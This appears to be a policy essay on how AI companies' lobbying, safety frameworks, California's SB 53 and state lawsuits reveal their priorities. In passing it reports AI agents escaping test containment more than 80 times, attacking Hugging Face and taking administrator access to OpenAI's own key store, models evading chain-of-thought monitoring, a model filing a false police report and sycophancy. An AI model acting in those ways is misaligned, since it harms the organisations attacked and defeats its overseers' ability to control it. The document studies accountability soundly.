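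OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on launch day, rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cyberattack. Within three months, a rating that had once called for a halt therefore applied to two more models on sale. This is consistent with the framework if the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI again makes that judgement. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for helping to improve AI itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised the company for admitting this but doubted that its precautions would be enough when it mattered most.

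In the same card, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at escaping chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. In September it had written that it took this trend seriously and that keeping models' reasoning readable was a core goal of its research. It has released two flagship models in a row that were each harder to monitor in this respect than the one before. The second launch is stronger evidence of how OpenAI ranks that goal, because by then it had known about the problem for at least ten weeks.

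## What companies say about regulation and what they lobby for

On 21 August 2026, while its largest training run was still on hold, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI safety law it had declined to support a year earlier. Lobbying should be good evidence of a company's priorities, since it is an attempt to change the rules the company will have to follow. But knowing which side a developer took isn't enough, because it can oppose a safety law for good reasons or support one for selfish reasons.

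### OpenAI from 2022 to 2026

In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of ability (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and became one of OpenAI's critics in 2026, told reporters that Altman stood out for his "actual actions", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

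Five weeks later, Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) revealed documents about OpenAI's work in Brussels. According to eDiscovery Today's summary of them, *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), OpenAI had repeatedly argued in 2022 that the EU's AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk", a label that requires transparency, traceability and human oversight. The text that the European Parliament approved included several of OpenAI's proposed amendments. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to loosen the act. OpenAI said that EU policymakers had asked for its views in September 2022 and that the act had changed a great deal since (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*).

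The timing counts slightly in OpenAI's favour, because the company gave the EU those views eight months before the Senate hearing. The two positions are also compatible, since Altman wanted licences only for models above a threshold that GPT-3 might not have reached. But the combination suited OpenAI, which favoured strict rules for future models and resisted them for products it was already selling. Eight days after the hearing, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the act, then took the remark back within two days.

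California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that were much closer to release. Mission Local describes a bill that required frontier developers to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, to undergo yearly outside audits and to maintain a kill switch. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would drive companies out of California and that Congress should set the rules. Wiener's reply, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, was that leaving would achieve nothing because the bill covered any company doing business in the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The following March, OpenAI asked the White House for freedom from state AI laws, as Nguyen reports in *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*

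Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the audits and the kill switch and relied mainly on disclosure. OpenAI took no public position on it. But in August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules once it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Lehane's letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), gives competition with China and duplication of rules as reasons.

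That same month, a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena from OpenAI on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time staff that had worked on SB 53. Calvin said the subpoena demanded all his private communications about the bill, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI issued it in its lawsuit with Musk, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project and its founder. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was working with Encode.

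The breadth of the demands supports Calvin's explanation. A list of donors would have answered much of Kwon's question, and messages about a state bill have little to do with whether OpenAI abandoned its nonprofit mission. In Kwon's favour, lawyers routinely ask for more than they need. But Encode refused to hand over any documents and had heard nothing more by October, which is odd if OpenAI badly wanted the answer. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great".

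OpenAI's position began to change before the Hugging Face break-in. After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI backed laws in New York and Illinois with stronger requirements, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Future of Life Institute had recorded the Illinois endorsement by early June 2026. In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. A week later, in a letter headed *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), OpenAI supported a California bill on children's safety with companion chatbots, which has little bearing on catastrophic risk.

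### Anthropic and its leaked bill

In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to penalise developers for actual catastrophes rather than enforce safety practices beforehand, and it opposed creating a new state agency for frontier models. Legislators made many of the changes. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

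CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that in June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a Republican plan to ban state AI regulation for ten years and asked for a national transparency standard instead. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

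On 16 October Politico published a draft of such a law that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. The table draws on Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. It also draws on the reply by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, which is quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

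| Subject | Anthropic's draft | Main objection | Cimino's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | They register with the Commerce Department but need no licence, and the developer may pay them | They will compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit | States should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators |
| Blocking a model | Commerce must persuade a federal court, which owes no deference to it or to the evaluators | This makes a dangerous model harder to stop | The power needs guarding against abuse, but the bar must not be so high that nobody uses it |
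| Size of the danger | Over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Too high | The figures come from California law, and it is probably time to reconsider them |
| State laws | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | States could not respond to new risks | The wording was "not precise enough" and Anthropic will rewrite it |

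Hashim adds that a court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim also credits the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act in several areas, including company security and the risks of automated AI research.

Cimino said congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's published proposals written as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted. He also said some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't limit regulation somewhere. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests won. He and Mowshowitz both suspect that Anthropic, which the government had already punished, was trying to protect itself.

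That suspicion is believable, but a company that cared a lot about safety might also want courts to check an administration that had blacklisted it. Mowshowitz notes that the government can already force a model offline without a formal process, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5. Fear of the government explains the demanding court test fairly well. It explains less well why evaluators should be allowed to certify themselves, which mainly helps the companies they evaluate.

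### Google, Meta and the election money

Google also opposed SB 1047, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to override state laws on frontier AI. Meta objected to SB 1047 because the bill could make developers of open models responsible for what other people did with them. In July 2025 Meta also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. Meta has been fairly consistent in public about disliking these rules, so its lobbying reveals little hypocrisy. That consistency isn't evidence that Meta gives safety a high priority.

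Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, the opposing fund that Brockman co-founded, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump fund. The New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections in 2026.

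Brockman gave as an individual, and some OpenAI employees have given money to the other side. Mission Local reports that Wiener's campaign for Congress benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars from Anthropic and OpenAI employees. A total of all political donations from people at OpenAI would therefore combine opposing priorities and wouldn't reflect those of the company or any one donor. Anthropic's gift is easier to interpret because the company made it, though the company also stood to gain from electing sympathetic politicians.

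### Opposition and support can both mislead

Someone can oppose a safety law and still value safety, though critics often argue that a company that lobbies against one can't. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who works outside the industry, wants federal rules for frontier AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but also "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. Bullock also criticized Anthropic's draft.

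A company might also oppose a state bill because it wants one federal rule. Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, later told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing it, and Khanna said federal regulation was better. But a company's preference for federal regulation can be self-interested. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that federal regulation is most likely when an industry fears multiplying state requirements more than any single federal rule. An industry in that position will ask for national standards whether or not it wants strict ones.

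Support is just as ambiguous. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in 1983 how a firm can profit from raising its rivals' costs, even when its own costs rise too. Roughly, the firm gains if

increase in the market price > increase in the firm's own cost per unit

If a rule adds $1 to a large firm's cost per unit and $3 to its smaller rivals' cost, and the market price rises by $2, the large firm earns an extra $1 on every unit it still sells. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the technology executive Darren Kimura argues that OpenAI's proposals could give it this kind of "moat" against newer companies, though he thinks the protections may also be necessary.

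SB 53 gives large AI companies fairly little protection from their smallest rivals, because only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. If complying cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company earning $10 billion and 2% from one earning $500 million. It would take 20% from a start-up earning $50 million, but that start-up is exempt. In 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to exempt smaller developers, the opposite of what a company trying to burden them would request. The argument that the law protects OpenAI from competition is stronger for large rivals that hadn't yet paid for the kind of monitoring OpenAI was already building.

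Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a related doubt about Amodei's call in September to slow AI development. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares, so a slowdown might have helped it keep its lead, even if Amodei was entirely sincere.

### Telling the explanations apart

The amendments a company asks for are more informative than whether it supports a bill, because they show which duties it wants to avoid. Under Lehane's proposal, OpenAI would have counted as compliant without doing anything new, since it had already committed to work with the federal testing centre and announced it would sign the EU code. Concern about duplication would justify letting companies send the same report to two regulators, but not accepting a voluntary federal agreement in place of a state law.

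Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 would also have made things easier for Anthropic. But when legislators adopted many of them, it moved from conditional support to saying the bill was probably worth passing. OpenAI's letter opposing the bill and Amodei's letter were both dated 21 August 2024 and concerned the same amended text. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as lobbying offers, and it favours Anthropic. OpenAI could say that no amendment would have answered its main objection, that states shouldn't set these rules. That defence would be stronger if OpenAI had then campaigned for a binding federal law, but in March 2025 it offered the White House voluntary cooperation. In August 2026, Lehane did call for a national law with mandatory standards and a way to pause development.

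OpenAI's request that August was specific and would apply to its own research, which counts in its favour. But its definition of a serious incident covered conduct that could breach a *third party's* security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI's agents had cooperated unnoticed inside the company's own systems for months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that alone doesn't seem to meet the definition.

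A position is also stronger evidence of a company's priorities if it was unpopular or expensive when the company took it. Altman's call for licensing won praise from senators when no licensing law was close to passing. Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state laws and backed SB 53 while the White House was trying to limit state regulation. In October 2025 the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". These positions therefore hurt Anthropic politically, though complying with SB 53 would cost little for a company that already published a safety framework. OpenAI deserves some credit too, because it backed the New York and Illinois laws while the administration was still trying to stop states from acting alone.

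Anthropic looks worse when its private lobbying is compared with its public statements. In public it said states should keep their powers unless Congress passed a rigorous law, but in private it circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws in return for what several safety advocates considered weak federal ones. Cimino's point about compromise explains some of the gap, since companies don't usually open negotiations by asking for everything they want, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic proposed weaker terms than a bipartisan bill already before Congress. The gap resembles the one between Altman's testimony and OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, and should count against Anthropic in the same way.

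### What lobbying records leave out

Federal lobbying reports list a company's spending and the subjects or bills it lobbied on, but they don't have to include its position or the wording it wanted. Without the leak, outsiders could have learned from such a report that Anthropic was lobbying on AI legislation, but not that its draft let evaluators certify themselves. The reports also leave out most of what trade groups say on a member's behalf and what executives do with their own money.

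Much of the argument over SB 53 also happened in private. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that the bill's opponents were making their case mostly in Wiener's office, whereas the fight over SB 1047 had been loud and public. OpenAI published its letter to Newsom, but outsiders still must rely largely on people like Calvin, who was on the other side, for an account of the negotiations.

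Even when a company's lobbying leaks, it can be hard to interpret. In late October 2026, Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had delayed a bill from Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on the risks of advanced AI. The delay counts against Anthropic if it was holding out for weaker rules, and in its favour if it was resisting a broad override of state laws. Legislators could settle many of these questions by publishing the amendments companies send them.

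### Reversals after a scandal

OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 came a month after it admitted responsibility for the break-in. A company that had always wanted strict rules would have made that request, and so would one that mainly wanted to repair its reputation. The Next Web also cites the cynical view that OpenAI was advertising how good its models were at hacking while taking credit for restraining them. OpenAI may equally have learned something in July about how dangerous an unreleased model can be. In that case the request reflects a change in its beliefs, and its priorities could be the same as they were in 2025.

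The earlier endorsement in Illinois is better evidence, because the break-in can't explain it. But OpenAI may have had another motive. It calls its strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that states adopt compatible rules which eventually become a national standard. A company that expected regulation anyway could support moderate state laws to make stricter or conflicting ones less likely. OpenAI's position on a bill that requires more than it already does would help show which motive mattered more.

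Anthropic, too, changed its public position after an embarrassment. In November, a month after the leak, Amodei set out principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. This is a clear improvement on the draft, but because he wrote it after the backlash, it is weak evidence of what Anthropic wanted when it circulated the draft.

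## When a state checks conduct against statements: California and OpenAI

SB 53 gives legal force to what companies write about safety, so they had good reason to lobby over it. Before the law took effect in January 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. Large developers must now publish a framework and follow it. In November 2026 California also sued OpenAI under two older laws, alleging that the company had misled the public about how carefully it tested its models. A state can demand documents that other outsiders never see, but it also chooses whom to investigate, and its complaint presents only one side.

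### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 lets a company decide most of what goes in its framework. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the framework must describe how the company assesses models for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, protects its systems and governs itself. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The company must review the framework every year and can rewrite it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

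When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish the results of the risk assessments it made under its framework and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, explains that a system card containing this information is enough. About every three months, the developer must also send the state any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

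The law bans "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about their frameworks. DLA Piper (2025) notes an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Sincere wishful thinking may therefore still be illegal. To win a case, California might have to show what a company's staff believed when the company made the statement. Outsiders couldn't find this out about Google's late model card, but a state with subpoenas might.

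Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. The California State Assembly's analysis lists amendments that added the good-faith exception, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody, so the July attack on Hugging Face may not have had to be reported on that ground. It might have counted under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. From 2027 the state will publish yearly reports on these incidents, but it will anonymise and combine the data, so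 outsiders won't be able to use the reports to compare AI developers as King and Lenox compared chemical companies.

The maximum fine of $1 million is small for a large developer. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 53 minutes. If it saw a one in five chance of the maximum fine, its expected fine would be $200,000, while the hypothetical six-week delay in an earlier section cost $60 million. Embarrassment and the prospect of a subpoena are probably stronger deterrents. Because such a small fine can't explain expensive compliance, outsiders could still treat a developer's decision to delay a launch for weeks to follow its framework as evidence of its priorities.

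### The Midas Project's two allegations

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The February allegation was about GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*), and the September one was about GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The table compares what OpenAI's frameworks call for, according to those two reports, with what OpenAI published.

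| | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework calls for | At a "High" cyber rating, safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities | A risk tier from one to three for each new model in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
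| What OpenAI published | A "High" rating, and a statement that these safeguards apply only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | Ratings under its older Preparedness Framework, with no tiers and no sections matching the four categories |
| OpenAI's reply | The framework's wording is ambiguous, and the model did not show long-range autonomy | It is "confident" that it complies, and the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach |

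OpenAI based its conclusion about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. SB 53 made the dispute over wording more serious, because OpenAI gave its interpretation of the framework in a safety report released with the model instead of amending the framework first.

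Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A safety framework isn't a contract, but a similar rule would give developers a reason to write clearly. If judges instead accept any plausible reading, developers will benefit from writing vaguely.

The September allegation is stronger because anyone can check whether a system card lists a tier. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the results of assessments it makes under its framework. The Preparedness Framework ratings probably cover many of the same cyberattack and weapons risks as the tiers. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the July break-in had just brought to public attention. OpenAI wasn't hiding the subject, though, since it published a test of whether Astra would repeat that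 kind of behaviour.

Writing down a tier takes little effort, so the omission suggests that OpenAI put a low value on following this particular document, though not necessarily on safety. OpenAI published the document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 and told Fortune that it explains how the company's safety practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". OpenAI seems to have written it for regulators while making its decisions under another document. If so, SB 53 most clearly binds OpenAI to the framework it uses less.

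Neither allegation is an official finding. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, so its silence doesn't mean it cleared OpenAI.

### What California says OpenAI did

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the state's 31-page complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, as The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported. It names the OpenAI Foundation and the business the foundation controls. Its two claims are unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public, and public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably endangers or disturbs a whole community. States have used nuisance law against companies that sold lead paint or opioids.

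The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites those two laws and not SB 53, though the unfair competition law allows claims based on breaches of other statutes. The older law also covers more kinds of statement. A false assurance that a test environment is secure can mislead customers even if nobody could connect it to a disaster on the scale SB 53 covers.

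The table pairs the assurances that California calls misleading with the conduct it alleges.

| What OpenAI assured the public, according to California | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It left out or removed the safeguards in its public models when it trained and tested experimental ones |
| It monitored its models closely | For weeks it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
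| It tested models in environments strong enough to contain them | It lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing |

The allegation that OpenAI removed safeguards during tests is the weakest of these. To find out how well a model can hack, a developer has to remove the training that makes it refuse. Otherwise the test measures its refusals rather than its ability. Removing safeguards is dangerous only if the test environment is poorly secured, and it contradicts OpenAI's assurances only if the company implied that it kept those safeguards on.

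The allegation about monitoring is the strongest, because OpenAI has admitted that before July it mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest. Whether that made its assurances misleading depends on their exact wording and on whether an ordinary reader would have taken them to cover every experiment.

OpenAI itself gave the figure of 80 to the attorney general's office. Outsiders can't tell whether that is a high rate without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, and the incidents weren't equally serious. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists cases involving the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In one case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys. That case shows a serious failure of containment, even if the others were minor.

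California also uses OpenAI's warnings against it. The company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it can't easily claim that it didn't know the danger. Its warnings make a careless decision look worse, just as a written estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of harm did for the company that recorded it before its launch.

### From an accident to a culture

Bonta calls the attack the predictable result of an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. This claim about priorities goes further than the facts in the opening pages of the complaint. The phrase "ignored or missed" leaves open whether staff saw the signs and carried on, in which case OpenAI may have preferred speed, or didn't see them, in which case it may only have been bad at monitoring. In the same passage, California alleges that OpenAI pressed on despite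 evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. Proof of that would support the explanation that OpenAI preferred speed.

A court could rule for California without deciding whether the state is right about OpenAI's culture. A statement can violate the unfair competition law if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the speaker intended. For the nuisance claim, the state will probably have to show that OpenAI knew it was creating a hazard, but not why it did so. A verdict against OpenAI would show that its statements were misleading or its tests were dangerous, but not what its priorities were.

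The lawsuit may still produce evidence that settles the matter. OpenAI's internal messages could show whether anyone proposed stronger monitoring before July, what it would have cost and who refused it. If a manager rejected a cheap improvement because it would have delayed a launch, that would support Bonta's explanation. Incompetence would be more likely if nobody thought of stronger monitoring.

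OpenAI responds that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of measures, which include a technical report, an independent report, notices to the affected organisations and stronger safeguards in its research systems. All of these came after the attack, so they don't rebut the charge that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading.

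California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. Bonta's office says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. Most companies facing a likely lawsuit would give the state as little as their lawyers thought they could, whatever their priorities, so this is weak evidence about OpenAI's priorities. But it fits poorly with the company's description of its effort as transparent.

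The state wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI pay back money, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. Together, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in penalties if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers that way. The court-ordered changes could matter more to OpenAI than a $400,000 penalty.

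On 22 November Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but the newsletter adds no evidence. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so for now the public has mostly seen the state's version.

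### Florida's suit

Florida had sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the break-in. According to Fortune (2026), Attorney General James Uthmeier accuses the company and Altman personally of putting fast releases and commercial gain above users' safety. He also alleges that they ignored warnings from experts inside and outside the company and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe, while it encouraged self-harm and violence.

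Bonta, a Democrat, and Uthmeier, a Republican, drew nearly the same conclusion about OpenAI's priorities from different conduct. Florida's case is about a product on sale and California's is about research, so their agreement is somewhat more informative than if both had sued over one accident. But both states relied heavily on OpenAI's disclosures, and consumer lawyers usually accuse the companies they sue of putting "profits before safety."

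The suits also differ over who is responsible. Bonta blames OpenAI's culture, so California doesn't have to identify who made the decisions. Uthmeier will need evidence of what Altman knew and decided, because his suit blames the chief executive.

In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's office claims personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements and alleges everything else on "information and belief". Lawyers use that phrase for things they have reason to think are true but can't yet prove. Authorities usually start in this position because they can read a company's promises long before they get its internal records.

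According to PPC Land, Florida cites OpenAI's April 2025 admission that GPT-4o had become sycophantic as evidence that the flattery was a designed feature. OpenAI had been unusually candid about the problem and described it as an accident of training.

Digital Policy Alert records that Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September. A ruling on that request would be more informative than the complaint because a judge would have to weigh some of the evidence from both sides, at least provisionally.

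### How much an enforcement action proves

An allegation shows mainly that an official thought a case was worth bringing. Some officials announce conclusions before investigating. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack and already described OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight". The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, about a joint demand by 15 states, refers to an experimental model that OpenAI had "released", although the agents had escaped from a test.

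A settlement is ambiguous for a different reason. A company that pays $50 million to end a case presumably expected to lose at least that much by continuing, but the loss could include legal fees, bad publicity and the release of embarrassing documents, all of which an innocent company might also pay to avoid. A settlement is better evidence if the company admits specific facts or the state publishes what it found.

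A court finding deserves the most weight because both sides could challenge the evidence. But in a civil case, a judge or jury usually needs to find only that a claim is more likely true than not, and decides only the legal questions presented. The jury in Musk's case against OpenAI ruled on a time limit and did not decide whether the company had stayed loyal to its mission.

An outsider who has already counted the break-in against OpenAI shouldn't count a lawsuit about it as a second piece of evidence. Only what the suit adds should count, such as the figure of 80 and the intrusion into OpenAI's own password system.

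The number of cases against a company is an even less reliable measure. Roughly,

expected cases = incidents × share that come to light × chance that an authority acts on one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that authorities act on a tenth of the incidents they hear about. A developer that has 40 incidents and reveals half of them can expect two cases, while one that has 100 and reveals 2% can expect 0.2. The more open developer would face ten times as many cases, despite having fewer than half as many incidents. A developer that doesn't monitor its agents would look even better, since it would have nothing to reveal.

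OpenAI's spokesperson said that California "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. There is some support for this. Four days before the state sued, several advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's SpaceX over incidents of this kind. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that an Anthropic model sent a false report to Philadelphia police and that another got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. California may have chosen OpenAI because the Hugging Face attack was the most serious case or the best known. Either would be a sensible reason to sue OpenAI first, but it wouldn't mean that OpenAI's rivals are safer.

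### Asking several companies the same questions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can partly avoid this problem because it can order companies to answer questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company about the deals between AI developers and the cloud companies that invest in them. In September 2025 it asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI but not Anthropic, how they tested and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children.

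Receiving one of these orders is almost no evidence against a company. The FTC picked Anthropic in 2024 because of its deals with Amazon and Google, and presumably left it out in 2025 because it didn't offer the kind of chatbot in question. The answers could be much more useful than a single lawsuit, because the companies are legally required to answer similar questions. However, the FTC keeps much of what it collects confidential and mainly publishes summaries. Its inquiry into the cloud deals also had little to do with whether companies were keeping safety promises.

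California could ask every large developer how often it has lost control of an agent in testing, how many tests it has run and how it searches for incidents. Outsiders could then start to judge whether 80 was unusual.

### Will developers become more reliable or just vaguer?

Legal duties should make some statements more reliable. A false claim about a test a developer has run could now bring a subpoena as well as a fine, so the developer's lawyers have a reason to ask for the evidence before the claim is published. The law also requires large developers to publish a framework that covers certain subjects, so they can't avoid scrutiny by publishing nothing.

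The same duties discourage companies from making promises. A company that writes "we will pause" may have to defend itself if it doesn't, so "we will consider pausing" is much safer wording. A company can also say less about catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts, where the law doesn't require it to say anything. The good-faith exception should limit this, but a cautious lawyer may still prefer silence. Florida's use of OpenAI's account of the sycophancy episode gives other companies a reason not to publish such accounts.

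Little evidence yet shows which effect is stronger. Soon after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, but it had begun to loosen that commitment in 2024, so the law probably explains little of the change. OpenAI's defence of the GPT-5.3-Codex release is more worrying because it relied on ambiguity in a framework and has not led to any public penalty.

Researchers could test this by counting the sentences in each framework that commit a developer to something an outsider could check, then comparing versions from before and after January 2026. Developers too small to fall under the law's framework rules would make a rough comparison group. Most likely, large developers will describe what they have done more accurately and promise less about what they will do. Their statements would then be better evidence of their conduct but reveal less about how they would behave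 under pressure.

### What New York and Illinois will add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline could make the reports better evidence of what a company believed, because the company has three days rather than 15 to choose the explanation that suits it best. But its first account is also more likely to contain honest mistakes.

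Illinois will go further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. It is the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits would cover companies whether or not they have had a scandal, whereas lawsuits rarely involve companies that haven't. An auditor could also examine records that the Midas Project can't see, such as any showing whether OpenAI privately assigned Astra risk tiers.

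Outside audits do not always improve conduct. In the chemical industry, outside auditors certified companies' management systems with no discernible effect on emissions or accidents. If auditors in Illinois check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass more easily than one that made demanding promises. An auditor could correct for this by also reporting which commitments were too vague to test.
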